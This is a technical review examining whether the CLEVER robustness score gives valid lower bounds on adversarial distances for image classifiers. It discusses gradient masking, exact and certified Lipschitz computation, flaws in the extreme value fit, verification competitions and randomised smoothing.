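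The two sides disagreed less about the staircase than the tone of their exchange suggests. Goodfellow had already written that CLEVER might give reasonable estimates if the user knew about the masking and could undo it, for example by removing the staircase. BPDA does roughly that. They disagreed mainly about how much a user can be expected to know. In the public code, the user has to specify the transformation, choosing from bit-depth reduction, JPEG compression and PNG compression.

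This weakens Weng and colleagues' original claim that CLEVER is an attack-independent measure for any neural network classifier. The score still doesn't depend on an attack's starting points, step sizes or search method. But the evaluator now has to find the layer that masks the gradient and choose a stand-in for it, which is also much of the work in designing an attack for a specific defence. Athalye and colleagues developed BPDA for that purpose. An evaluator who overlooks the layer will overestimate robustness with either method.

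### Masking without a layer to replace

Some networks have no such layer, so BPDA has nothing to replace. Gomes points out that a network can learn to mask its gradients during training, even when nothing in its design is an obvious cause.

CLEVER may be more reliable than attacks on some of these networks, because it uses only the length of the gradient. Masking that turns the gradient in the wrong direction misleads an attack but does not by itself make the gradient shorter. In Gomes's tests, the average length was 0.74 for a network trained on large single-step adversarial examples, compared with 0.07 for an ordinary network and 0.02 for one trained on PGD examples. Longer gradients would tend to lower the CLEVER score, and a low score would be correct for the first network, since PGD fools it every time. But Gomes did not compute CLEVER scores, and measured the gradient of the loss at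 the test pictures, whereas CLEVER uses the gradient of the margin at random points around them.

*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* also found a very spiky loss surface, with many local minima that stop gradient descent. Such spikes would probably lower a CLEVER score too. The main danger for CLEVER is masking that makes the network look flat.

Evaluators can't always recognise gradient masking in advance. Athalye and colleagues listed five typical signs, such as black-box attacks doing better than attacks with full access, and some later papers treated the absence of these signs as evidence that a defence does not mask its gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) gives a counterexample. Parametric noise injection, a defence that adds random noise inside the network, shows none of the five signs and improves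 robustness against ordinary gradient attacks. But when the attack averages its gradients over many random draws, the network is less robust with the noise than without it. A CLEVER user who relied on the five signs could therefore wrongly conclude that the network's gradients needed no correction.

### A later test on binarized networks

Later papers often cite Goodfellow's objection without the reply. McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance*, write that Goodfellow gave examples of successful attacks that CLEVER failed to penalise. Goodfellow's report contains only the constructed counterexample and the arguments about computer arithmetic, with no attack experiments.

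Gupta and Ajanthan (2020), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, did compute CLEVER scores for networks with masked gradients. They studied binarized networks, whose weights can take only two values. On CIFAR-10, at an l-infinity radius of 8/255, PGD reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to zero, but a network with binary weights kept 27% accuracy and one with binary weights and activations kept 9%. The cause was again saturation in the softmax. When Gupta and Ajanthan multiplied the class scores by a suitable constant before the softmax, which doesn't change the network's decisions, PGD reduced the accuracy of both binarized networks to nearly zero.

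They then computed l1 CLEVER scores using two methods to choose the constant. One picked the constant that made the singular values of the network's matrix of derivatives average 1, and the other picked the constant that gave the loss the greatest curvature.

| Constant | Binary weights | Binary weights and activations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| 0.01 | 0.88 | 3.16 |
| Chosen from the derivatives | 0.41 | 0.31 |
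| Chosen from the curvature | 0.35 | 0.28 |

The four scores in each column are for classifiers that make the same decisions and therefore have the same minimal adversarial distances. Yet the highest score in the last column is more than 11 times the lowest.

Gupta and Ajanthan treated the lower scores as improved bounds and, citing Goodfellow, attributed the higher ones to masking. But masking in the softmax should not affect CLEVER as published, because a constant applied to the raw class scores cancels out. The most likely explanation is that their software, a general-purpose robustness toolbox, computed CLEVER from the softmax probabilities.

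For the cat-and-dog classifier, using raw scores gives an l2 CLEVER score of 0.28, whatever constant multiplies them. Using probabilities gives 0.24, which is the margin of 0.60 divided by the steepest slope of 2.5. Multiplying the raw scores by 100 raises the probability margin to almost 1, its maximum, but raises the steepest slope to 250, so the CLEVER score falls to 0.004. If random samples missed the narrow zone where the probabilities change, the score would rise to the cap instead.

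Gupta and Ajanthan used 50 batches of 10 points, about a thousandth of the number in the published algorithm, which probably added some error. Their table also has no l1 attack distances, so readers can't tell from it which scores, if any, were valid lower bounds. The experiment is better evidence about the software than about the published algorithm. The protection that Weng and colleagues claimed from using logits disappears if a user passes probabilities to the program instead.

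## Does extreme value theory recover the true Lipschitz constant?

When a CLEVER score fails as a lower bound, the estimate of L, the local Lipschitz constant, must be wrong. Measuring that error directly requires the true value of L, which researchers can compute only for small networks.

### Computing the constant exactly

*Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) introduced LipMIP, which finds L by mixed-integer programming. Tjeng and colleagues had already used such programs to represent a network's scores, with a variable for each ReLU that is 1 when the ReLU is on and 0 when it is off. LipMIP also represents the gradient. Backpropagation passes the gradient through a ReLU only when it is on, so the program multiplies the gradient by the ReLU's variable. Linear constraints can express this product exactly if the program has bounds on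 the gradient's size. A solver then searches the whole region for the largest gradient norm. Jordan and Dimakis applied the method to changes measured in the l1 and l-infinity norms, but not in l2.

Software can compute the wrong slope at a kink. The function 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals x everywhere, so its slope is always 1, but PyTorch computes a slope of 2 at x = 0. Random samples almost never land exactly on a kink, but a solver that searches for the largest gradient would select it. Jordan and Dimakis proved that this error can occur only if the kinks of different ReLUs line up in special ways, which almost all ReLU networks avoid.

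### How far off the estimates were

They trained 20 networks, each with three hidden layers of 20 ReLUs, to tell the digits 1 and 7 apart. For each network they computed L in 20 balls around random points. They also tested networks trained on synthetic data with 10 features, and untrained networks with random weights and 16 features, over all inputs with features between 0 and 1. CLEVER used 512,000 samples, as published, and the public code's default fit settings. For comparison, they recorded the largest gradient norm at 1,000 random points, without fitting a distribution.

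The table gives mean errors in the estimate of L. The last column shows how CLEVER's error affects the score, so 1.59 means the score is 59% above the safe radius computed from the true L.

| Networks | Norm and region | Largest of 1,000 samples | CLEVER | Score divided by safe radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | l-infinity, radius 0.1 | −42% | −37% | 1.59 |
| Synthetic data | l-infinity, whole range | −33% | +28% | 0.78 |
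| MNIST | l1, radius 0.1 | −44% | −38% | 1.62 |
| MNIST | l1, radius 0.2 | −35% | −27% | 1.37 |
| Random weights | l1, whole range | −30% | −13% | 1.15 |
| Synthetic data | l1, whole range | −29% | +4% | 0.96 |

The +4% figure for CLEVER is based on the assumption that the published table swaps the labels for CLEVER and LipMIP. The table lists an error of zero for CLEVER and 4.18% for LipMIP, but all the errors are measured relative to LipMIP, so LipMIP's own error should be zero.

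On the MNIST networks, the fit left most of the gap between the largest sampled gradient norm and L, which it was meant to close. CLEVER improved slightly on the simpler method, but it also used 512 times as many samples, so the improvement may not come from the fit. On the synthetic data in l-infinity, the fit overestimated L by 28%. A sampled gradient norm cannot exceed L, so the entire overestimate must come from the extrapolation.

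The conversion in the last column also slightly understates how much CLEVER scores are inflated. The score depends on 1 divided by the estimate, so an underestimate raises it by more than an equally large overestimate lowers it. If the errors vary between balls, the average inflation is therefore larger than the mean error suggests.

Jordan and Dimakis tracked a network during training on synthetic data with two features and found that all the estimates got worse as training progressed. This makes CLEVER less useful for comparing a model before and after training, because a change in the score may partly reflect a change in the error.

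These tests cover very small networks, and the balls were centred on random points instead of real digits. CLEVER also has little speed advantage at this size. On the MNIST networks in l-infinity, it took 21 seconds on average and the exact method took 69.

### What the hardness theorem rules out

LipMIP can take exponential time in the worst case, and Jordan and Dimakis proved that a fast method with a useful guarantee is very unlikely to exist. They showed that, for l1 and l-infinity, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of order d^(1−c) of the true constant, for any positive constant c, where d is the size of the network's description. With c = 0.1 and d = 10,000, d^(1−c) is about 4,000, although the theorem describes how the factor grows with d and not its value at a particular size. The proof assumes the exponential time hypothesis, a widely held conjecture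 that certain logic problems take exponential time to solve.

CLEVER draws a fixed number of samples, so it runs in polynomial time. The theorem covers deterministic algorithms, and CLEVER is deterministic if the user fixes its random seed. So there must be ReLU networks on which its estimate is wrong by a very large factor, and some would remain even with a better curve fit or a larger fixed sample.

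The theorem doesn't show how often such networks occur in practice, and the Lipschitz constant is much easier to estimate for some kinds of network. *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025) studies very wide networks with random weights and no bias terms. When p is at least 2, the gradient at one arbitrary point gives the Lipschitz constant over all inputs to within a logarithmic factor, with high probability. This fails for p below 2. In l1, for example, the constant grows roughly with the square root of the number of features, while the largest entry of a typical gradient grows far more slowly. The random networks in the table do not test this result, because they had only 16 ReLUs per layer. The result also does not extend to trained networks, which are the ones evaluators need to score.

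### An average error of 1% and an estimate of 127

A second comparison was much more favourable to CLEVER on average. In *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks*, Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues (2022) developed lipDT, which computes lower and upper bounds on the true constant. It splits the input region into boxes, computes a range for the gradient in each, and discards boxes that cannot contain the maximum. It also rounds every range outwards, so the bounds remain valid despite rounding errors.

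Zhou and colleagues trained networks with one input and one hidden layer to fit 11 data points, and computed each network's true Lipschitz constant, its steepest slope between −5 and 5. CLEVER's average error was about −1%. But for a network with 3,000 ReLUs, after 251 passes through the training data, CLEVER estimated the constant at about 127, when the true value was 2.4456. Its estimates after all the other passes, up to pass 2,500, were below 4. A robustness score based on 127 would be about 52 times too small.

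Without lipDT, nobody could have ruled out a real jump in the constant, because training is random and can briefly produce a very steep network. Goodfellow had warned that CLEVER gives no sign when it fails, and this failure did not involve masked gradients. Repeating the estimate with new random samples might have revealed the problem, but it would not catch the MNIST errors if every run missed the same steep regions.

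The number of inputs probably explains most of the difference between the two studies. With one input, 3,000 ReLUs in a single layer divide the line into at most 3,001 straight pieces. At the published settings, 512,000 samples would put an average of 170 points on each piece, so they would probably find the steepest one. With 784 inputs, the first 20 ReLUs alone can divide the space into about a million (2²⁰) regions, and the two later layers can divide it much further. A small ball overlaps only some of these regions, but the samples may still miss the steepest one.

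The average error can also be close to zero when the network is nearly linear. Zhou and colleagues tested an MNIST network in a ball of radius 0.001, where CLEVER's error was less than a millionth. Their own method got an exact answer there without splitting, which indicates that the network was linear throughout the ball. In that case every sample has the same gradient, so one sample would have been enough.

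### When exact methods fail too

In another, deliberately difficult test, Zhou and colleagues used a random network with two inputs and two hidden ReLUs, and searched a region extending only 10⁻⁷ in each direction around the point where the kinks of the two ReLUs cross. The true constant was 0.323. CLEVER returned 0.282, and LipMIP, which is exact in theory, returned 0.041, which is 87% too low.

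The published weights show that the kinks divide the region into four parts, where the l1 norm of the gradient is 0, 0.041, 0.282 and 0.323. Both methods found the correct gradient for one part but missed the steepest part. Zhou and colleagues attribute LipMIP's error to rounding. Rounding may also explain CLEVER's error, since its released code uses 32-bit numbers. Near this point, such numbers are almost 5 × 10⁻⁷ apart, more than twice the width of the region, so rounding would turn all the random samples into at most four distinct points.

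This problem is narrow, since CLEVER and LipMIP eventually agreed with lipDT when Zhou and colleagues enlarged the region. But it means that the reference values in Jordan and Dimakis's comparison are exact only up to rounding errors, which are probably far too small to explain a 37% gap in a ball of radius 0.1.

### Does the limit theorem apply?

The extreme value theorem justifies CLEVER's use of a reverse Weibull distribution only if the distribution of the maximum converges to a limit that is not concentrated at a single value. ReLU networks do not meet this condition.

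An appendix to Weng and colleagues' original paper contains the reason. With one hidden layer, each ReLU is on at one side of a flat boundary and off at the other. These boundaries divide the input space into regions, and the gradient is constant within each region. With U hidden ReLUs and d inputs, there are at most

C(U, 0) + C(U, 1) + … + C(U, d)

regions, where C(U, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the U ReLUs. Three ReLUs and two inputs give at most 1 + 3 + 3 = 7. The gradient norm can therefore take only finitely many values. Weng and colleagues' theorem describes its cumulative distribution as piecewise linear, but their proof shows a staircase. Deeper ReLU networks also have a finite number of on-off patterns, each with a single gradient, so the same argument applies to them.

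Suppose the steepest region fills a share s of the ball. The chance that the largest of n samples is below L is (1 − s)^n, which approaches zero as n grows. Shifting and rescaling the maximum cannot produce a reverse Weibull distribution in the limit, because the chance that the maximum is at or below a given level is 1 if the level is at least L, and at most (1 − s)^n otherwise.

For a ReLU network, if any sample lands in the steepest region, the largest sampled norm is already L and a fit can only make the estimate worse. If none does, the theorem gives no reason to think that the extrapolation will make up the difference. Suppose a ball has three regions with gradient norms of 1, 2 and 4, which fill 90%, just under 10%, and one ten-millionth of its volume. The chance that any of 512,000 samples lands in the third region is only 5%. Otherwise, practically every batch has a maximum of 2,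 and nothing in the data indicates that a steeper region exists.

This may also explain the estimate of 127. With one input, most batches would include the steepest piece or one almost as steep, so many of the 500 maxima would be identical. Fitting a smooth curve to such data is unstable. Zhou and colleagues did not investigate the cause. However, the sampled slopes could not have exceeded 2.4456, so the error must have arisen in the fit.

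This objection alone is not enough to dismiss the method. It does not apply to networks with smooth activations, such as tanh, because their gradients can vary continuously. A large ReLU network may also have so many regions in a ball that the gradient norm looks continuous in 1,024 samples. A reverse Weibull curve might then fit the sampled maxima well, although the theorem does not guarantee it.

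### Why a good fit does not fix the end point

Weng and colleagues checked the fit with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the observed and fitted cumulative distributions. They counted a fit as acceptable if the test did not reject it at the 5% level. Across 11 networks, three kinds of target and two norms, the share of acceptable fits ranged from 93.3% to 100%. The lowest rates were for the bounded-ReLU network on MNIST, where many scores were also too high.

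Most of the reported pass rates were 99% or higher, but even perfect data should pass only about 95% of the time. This is because a properly calibrated test at the 5% level rejects a correct curve 5% of the time. The standard test is valid only for a curve chosen before seeing the data. CLEVER fits the curve to the same maxima that it then tests, which makes the test too lenient.

More importantly, the test compares the curves where the data lie, while CLEVER uses the curve's end point. In the earlier example with rare large norms, the maxima cluster around 1.2 and follow a reverse Weibull curve with shape 20 and an end point of 4. The table compares this curve with three others that match it at the 10th and 90th percentiles. The last column uses a margin of 2.

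| Curve | End point | Largest gap from the true curve | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse Weibull, shape 20 (true) | 4 | none | 0.50 |
| Reverse Weibull, shape 10 | 2.6 | 2 percentage points | 0.76 |
| Reverse Weibull, shape 40 | 6.7 | 1 percentage point | 0.30 |
| Gumbel | none | 2 percentage points | 0 |

With 500 maxima, the test normally rejects a curve only if the gap exceeds about 6 percentage points. All four curves would usually pass, including the Gumbel, which has no upper end point. Because the released code penalises large shape parameters, it would favour the curve with shape 10, which gives a score that is 50% too high.

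Weng and colleagues' own results show the same pattern. On Inception-v3, every fit passed the test, but many of the l2 scores were still above the Carlini-Wagner distance. On the CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer, every fit also passed, but the average l2 score for the runner-up class was more than twice the average attack distance. That network has a smooth activation, so the staircase distribution cannot explain the errors in its scores.

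### Where the random samples fall

The volume of a ball in d dimensions is proportional to its radius to the power d. For MNIST, d is 784, so an inner ball with 98% of the full radius contains 0.98⁷⁸⁴ of the volume, or about 1.3 parts in 10 million. If an evaluator draws 512,000 points uniformly from the full ball, the expected number in the inner ball is 0.07. Attacks on ordinary networks find adversarial examples within 1.4 of the picture, and if the full ball has a radius of 5, that region contains around 10⁻⁴³³ of the volume.

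The released code avoids this problem. Cook (2025), in *Generate random points inside a sphere*, notes that drawing the distance from the centre uniformly produces too many points near the centre. To sample uniformly by volume, one has to multiply the radius by u^(1/d), where u is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. This factor is nearly always close to 1 when d is large. But *estimate_gradient_norm.py* draws the l2 length uniformly between 0 and about 3, so 47% of its points are within 1.4 of the picture. The extreme value theorem requires only independent samples from a single distribution, not uniform ones, and L remains the upper limit as long as the samples can reach every part of the ball. However, only 2% of the points fall in the outermost 2% of the radius, which holds almost all of the volume.

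Neither method makes samples likely to fall in the direction of the nearest adversarial example. In 784 dimensions, a random change of length 1.4 typically moves the picture only 1.4/28 = 0.05 along the line to that example, and the chance that a random direction is within 45 degrees of the line is about 10⁻¹¹⁹. Attacks find such directions by following the gradient, but CLEVER doesn't use the gradient's direction to choose its points. If the network is steep only along a few directions, samples at the right distance will still miss the steep part.

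For l-infinity samples, the code fixes the scale of the changes at 0.1. The theorem then supports scores only up to 0.1, although the paper gives a radius of 5 for all experiments. The average l-infinity scores for the bounded-ReLU network on MNIST were between 0.117 and 0.257. If Weng and colleagues used this setting, those averages were above the limit, regardless of how good the fit was.

Another implementation, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), reduces the number of distinct samples. Its documentation describes a pool of random points whose size is a chosen factor times the batch size. With a factor of 10 and 1,024 points per batch, batches drawn from this pool contain at most 10,240 distinct points in total, however many batches the user requests. The same large gradients then appear in many batches, so the maxima are not independent, although the fit requires them to be.

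### How the two errors can cancel

All of these problems can make the score too high, but the bound is often too cautious even with the true L. The score exceeds the minimal adversarial distance only if the first error is larger than the second:

score / minimal distance = (true L / estimated L) × (safe radius / minimal distance).

For example, when CLEVER was tested against Reluplex on a small MNIST network with 20 ReLUs per layer, the average score was 0.043 and the average exact distance was 0.078. If the estimate of L was 37% too low there, as on Jordan and Dimakis's networks of similar size, the true lower bound on the distance was only about 0.027. The score would then have been 59% higher than the bound, but still well below the exact distance.

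This kind of cancellation makes scores look sound but doesn't make them reliable for comparing models. Suppose two models both have a minimal distance of 1 but have safe radii of 0.3 and 0.8. If CLEVER inflates both radii by a factor of 1.6, the scores are 0.48 and 1.28. The second model looks more than twice as robust as the first, and its score is above the true distance.

A smaller ball makes the bound less conservative, but it does not reliably improve the estimate of L. In Jordan and Dimakis's l1 tests, the estimate was 38% too low at a radius of 0.1 and 27% too low at 0.2. It was almost perfect at a radius of 0.001, but any score computed from that ball would be capped at 0.001.

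### Estimates with a confidence interval

Researchers in robotics and control have continued to estimate Lipschitz constants in this way, and some have added safeguards that CLEVER lacks. They often need a limit on how quickly the error of a learned model can grow as a robot moves away from the data. *Planning with Learned Dynamics* is one example. *Planning with Learned Dynamics* (2020) fits a reverse Weibull curve to sampled maxima, as CLEVER does, but uses the upper end of a confidence interval as the estimate:

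estimate of L = fitted location + Φ⁻¹(ρ) × ξ,

where ρ is the probability, chosen by the user, that the estimate should exceed the true constant, Φ⁻¹ converts it into a number of standard errors, and ξ is the standard error of the fitted location. If the location is 4, its standard error is 0.5 and ρ is 95%, the estimate is 4 + 1.645 × 0.5 = 4.82. With a margin of 2, this would lower a CLEVER score from 0.50 to 0.41.

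*Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning* (2021) uses a similar interval, but only if the fit first passes a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. *Statistical Safety and Robustness Guarantees for Feedback Motion Planning* (2022) adds a check on the type of distribution. It fits a general family that includes all three extreme value distributions and accepts the result only if the shape parameter is negative, which means the distribution has a finite upper end point, as CLEVER assumes from the start.

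These checks are improvements, but they depend on the same assumptions about the curve. The confidence interval covers random variation in the fit if the maxima follow a reverse Weibull distribution, but it does not cover a steep region that no sample has reached. In the example with gradient norms of 1, 2 and 4, nearly all the maxima are 2, and an interval around 2 would be narrow and wrong. The check on the sign can also be inconclusive. A reverse Weibull shape of 20 corresponds to a parameter of −1/20 in the general family, close enough to zero that random variation among 500 maxima could change its sign.

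Some later work uses the fitted location alone, without an interval. *Data-Driven Abstraction-Based Control Synthesis* (2022) estimates it from slopes between pairs of nearby points. The procedure in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) follows Wood and Zhang's original method and takes its pairs from recorded data.

Sampling is easier to justify in these applications than for image classifiers. A robot's state usually has far fewer dimensions than a picture, and the real system is often a black box that engineers can observe only at individual points. An evaluator who has a neural network's weights can instead compute a guaranteed upper bound on its Lipschitz constant. *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning* notes that guaranteed methods could replace the statistical estimate for all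 of its constants except the one that involves the unknown true system.

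## What do evaluators use now beside or in place of these scores?

General-purpose toolkits still include both attack distances and CLEVER. IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) has one CLEVER function for a chosen target class and another for all rival classes. Its `empirical_robustness` function runs an attack on a set of inputs and returns the average perturbation size. The documentation describes this as "the minimal perturbation that the attacker must introduce", but it is only an upper bound on that minimum.

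The documentation also gives no rule for failed attempts, although excluding them can nearly double a mean or cut it by more than half. It lists CLEVER settings such as the number of samples, the sampling radius and the norm. It contains no warning that the score can exceed the minimal adversarial distance, or that it changes if the model returns probabilities instead of raw class scores.

Other toolkits put more weight on accuracy. Holistic AI's *Metrics* presents empirical robustness alongside accuracy on attacked inputs. HEART's *Evaluation Metrics*, the guide to an extension of ART, compares a model's performance before and after an attack. It reports performance on all inputs separately from performance on those the model got right before the attack. If a model classifies 80 of 100 pictures correctly and the attack leaves 40 of those correct, its accuracy under attack is 40% on all the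 pictures and 50% on the ones it originally got right. Comparing one model's accuracy on all inputs with another's accuracy on the inputs it originally got right can rank the models wrongly.

### What recent papers mean by CLEVER

Some recent papers use the name CLEVER for other quantities. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of how strongly small input changes affect a model's output probabilities. It uses CLEVER as a baseline, but takes the score to be the length of the margin's gradient, not the margin divided by that length. Suppose one network has a margin of 1 and a gradient of length 2 throughout the ball, and another has a margin of 4 and a gradient of length 4. The published CLEVER score is 0.5 for the first and 1 for the second, so the second looks more robust. Gradient length alone makes the first look more robust,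 because its gradient is shorter.

One of their tables also contains an error. It lists a CLEVER value of 0.02 before adversarial training and 2.02 after it, but lists the change as a 42.61% reduction. A reduction of that size to 2.02 would have started from about 3.52.

*Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) departs further from the original. Its "CLEVER score" for a class is the average l2 distance between 100 samples of that class. The calculation doesn't use a margin, gradient or classifier, so two models tested on the same samples would get the same score.

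Linear estimates of distance cause similar confusion. *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (2026) studies classifiers that first predict concepts and then use them to choose a class. It measures the smallest change in the concepts that alters the class, using a linear approximation when the second stage is nonlinear. The paper calls the results conservative lower bounds, but a linear approximation can overestimate the distance. For example, DeepFool's first step from x = 0.1 on the margin x² − 1 was more than five times the true distance.

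Other papers describe CLEVER more carefully. The survey *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) lists it as an estimate of a lower bound. *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?* (2026) adapts the idea to attacks that make a person vanish from an object detector's output. Its score, Quad-CLEVER, predicts how much computation an attack will need relative to others, and the paper states that the score is not a certified radius. Researchers can check its predictions by running the attacks.

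### Why leaderboards report accuracy

RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack at a fixed radius, such as 8/255 in the l-infinity norm for CIFAR-10. Its developers wanted a standard test that would measure many models reliably with a reasonable amount of computation. An attack designed for one defence may find more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, but its results are hard to compare with those for another defence.

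A standard test is vulnerable to gradient masking, so RobustBench restricts which models can enter. It excludes, for example, classifiers whose gradients are zero by design, such as Goodfellow's staircase. The restrictions make the rankings more reliable for the models that remain, but the accuracies are still not guarantees. AttackBench's leaderboard ranks attacks instead of models.

### Following one layer through linear bounds

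A certified lower bound requires a limit on the margin that holds everywhere in the ball. Linear bound propagation computes one by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines. Fast-Lin, from "Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks", and its successor CROWN both work this way.

Suppose a network has two features and two ReLUs, with

z1 = x1 + x2, z2 = x1 − x2, and margin g = ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2).

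At the input (1, 0.5), z1 is 1.5, z2 is 0.5 and the margin is 1. To check whether changing each feature by up to 0.4 can alter the label, the method proceeds as follows:

1. Find the range of each ReLU's input. The features range from 0.6 to 1.4 and from 0.1 to 0.9, so z1 lies between 0.7 and 2.3, and z2 between −0.3 and 1.3.
2. Replace each ReLU with a linear expression. The first ReLU is always on, so its output is z1. The second can switch off. Its output never rises above the line joining its values at the two ends of the range, which is 0.8125·z2 + 0.24375.
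3. Write the result in terms of the features. This gives g ≥ 0.1875·x1 + 1.8125·x2 − 0.24375.
4. Find the lowest value of this expression. Both coefficients are positive, so the minimum is at x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0.1, where the expression equals 0.05.

The margin therefore stays positive, which proves that no l-infinity change of up to 0.4 alters the label. A cruder method would subtract the highest value of the second ReLU from the lowest value of the first, giving 0.7 − 1.3 = −0.6, which is too low to prove this. That calculation uses x1 = 0.6 for one ReLU and x1 = 1.4 for the other, but x1 can't have both values at once. Linear bounds avoid this contradiction because they represent how both ReLUs depend on the same features.

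Repeating the calculation at other radii gives a certified distance of about 0.417, compared with 0.25 from the cruder method. The true minimal distance is 0.5, because the margin equals 2·x2 whenever x1 is larger than x2, and x2 has to fall from 0.5 to zero.

If a ReLU adds to the margin, the method needs a line below the ReLU. Fast-Lin uses a line through zero with the same slope as the upper line. CROWN can choose a different slope, usually 1 if most of the range is positive and 0 if most of it is negative. For a range from −0.3 to 1.3, the area between the lower line and the ReLU is 0.045 with CROWN and 0.195 with Fast-Lin. In a deep network, loose lines in early layers widen the ranges in later layers, so small errors can grow quickly.

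### What complete verifiers can handle

A complete verifier closes the remaining gap by splitting the problem into cases, a method called branch and bound. The example needs only one split, on the sign of z2. If z2 is positive, the margin is 2·x2, which stays positive up to a radius of 0.5. If z2 is negative, the margin is x1 + x2, which stays positive up to 0.75. The exact distance is the smaller radius, 0.5. A larger network with many ReLUs that can switch may need an enormous number of splits.

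*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 tools on rented cloud machines. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound and ran on a single graphics card. In the main track, it proved the required property or found a counterexample in 3,164 of 3,373 cases. The table shows some of its results.

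| Networks | Parameters | Time limit per case | Cases settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 177 of 200 |
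| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Some of the VGG-16 cases allowed changes to only one pixel, whereas the much smaller transformers contain operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines. The organisers of the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet tests also removed pictures that plain CROWN could already verify, so the table understates the share of ordinary test pictures that the tool could settle.

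The collision-avoidance cases originally took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved many of them in about two seconds. On TinyImageNet, it typically found a counterexample in just over one second, while many proofs took 20 to 40 seconds. These times are for one radius, and finding a picture's minimal distance requires searching over several.

Splitting accounts for a large part of this progress. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, ran PGD and then tried linear bounds without splitting. It settled 1,551 cases, about half as many as the winner. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 cases. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

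A certificate can still be wrong if the verifier has a bug or mishandles rounding. The judges marked one answer from α,β-CROWN and 94 from NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. Some errors may go unnoticed. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases, 77 more than the winner, but the organisers had removed nearly all pictures with known adversarial examples from that test, so a false proof was unlikely to be detected. ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other tests. Ladner and colleagues name checkable proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

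### Certified Lipschitz bounds

Evaluators can also keep CLEVER's formula but replace the sampled estimate of L with a proven upper bound, so that any error makes the resulting distance too small.

For the two-ReLU network, multiplying the layers' limits certifies only half the true distance. An l-infinity change of size 1 can change each ReLU's input by at most 2, and the margin depends on both ReLUs, so the product gives L ≤ 4. With a margin of 1, the certified distance is 0.25. The gradient near the input is either (0, 2) or (1, 1), so the true L is 2 and the formula would give the exact distance of 0.5. The layer-by-layer bound on L is too large because it assumes that the worst changes to both ReLUs can happen together.

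Certified local bounds are a compromise between loose global bounds and exact local constants, which are intractable to compute in general, as *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) notes. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) computes them for MNIST networks in regions with radii from 1/256 to 1/2. For two networks, one trained normally and one trained for robustness, it finds that the bounds broadly agree with attack results.

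The final step from L to a distance can add more slack. A common certificate limits the l2 change in the whole list of class scores, so the difference between two scores can change by up to √2 times that limit. With a margin of 2 and a limit of 4, the certified distance is 2/(4√2), or about 0.35. If 4 limited the change in the margin instead, the distance would be 0.5.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing uses random samples and still gives a guarantee, though for a modified classifier. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input and returns the class that the original network predicts most often. Let p_A be the probability of the most common class under this noise, and p_B that of the next most common. Zhang and colleagues give the l2 radius within which the smoothed classifier's answer cannot change:

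r = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)],

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve.

For the cat-and-dog classifier, the l2 distance to the boundary is 0.28. With noise of σ = 0.25, the label stays "cat" about 86.9% of the time. Φ⁻¹(0.869) is 1.12 and Φ⁻¹(0.131) is −1.12, so the certified radius is 0.25 × 1.12 = 0.28, equal to the exact distance. In practice, an evaluator has to estimate p_A by counting. If 869 of 1,000 noisy copies are labelled "cat", p_A is at least about 0.83 with 99.9% confidence, which lowers the certified radius to about 0.24.

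Smoothing only has to estimate a proportion from its samples, rather than a maximum as CLEVER does, and the standard confidence interval for a proportion needs no assumption about the shape of the network. Gradient masking doesn't affect the certificate because smoothing uses no gradients.

The number of samples limits the radius. Even if all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, the evaluator can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p_A is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. A million copies would raise it to about 4.3σ. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the pictures harder to classify. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, who established this form of the guarantee in 2019, certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet at an l2 radius of 0.5.

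This guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, which runs the original network many times for each input. Anyone who wants the guarantee has to deploy the smoothed classifier in place of the original network.

### Rare events and average scores

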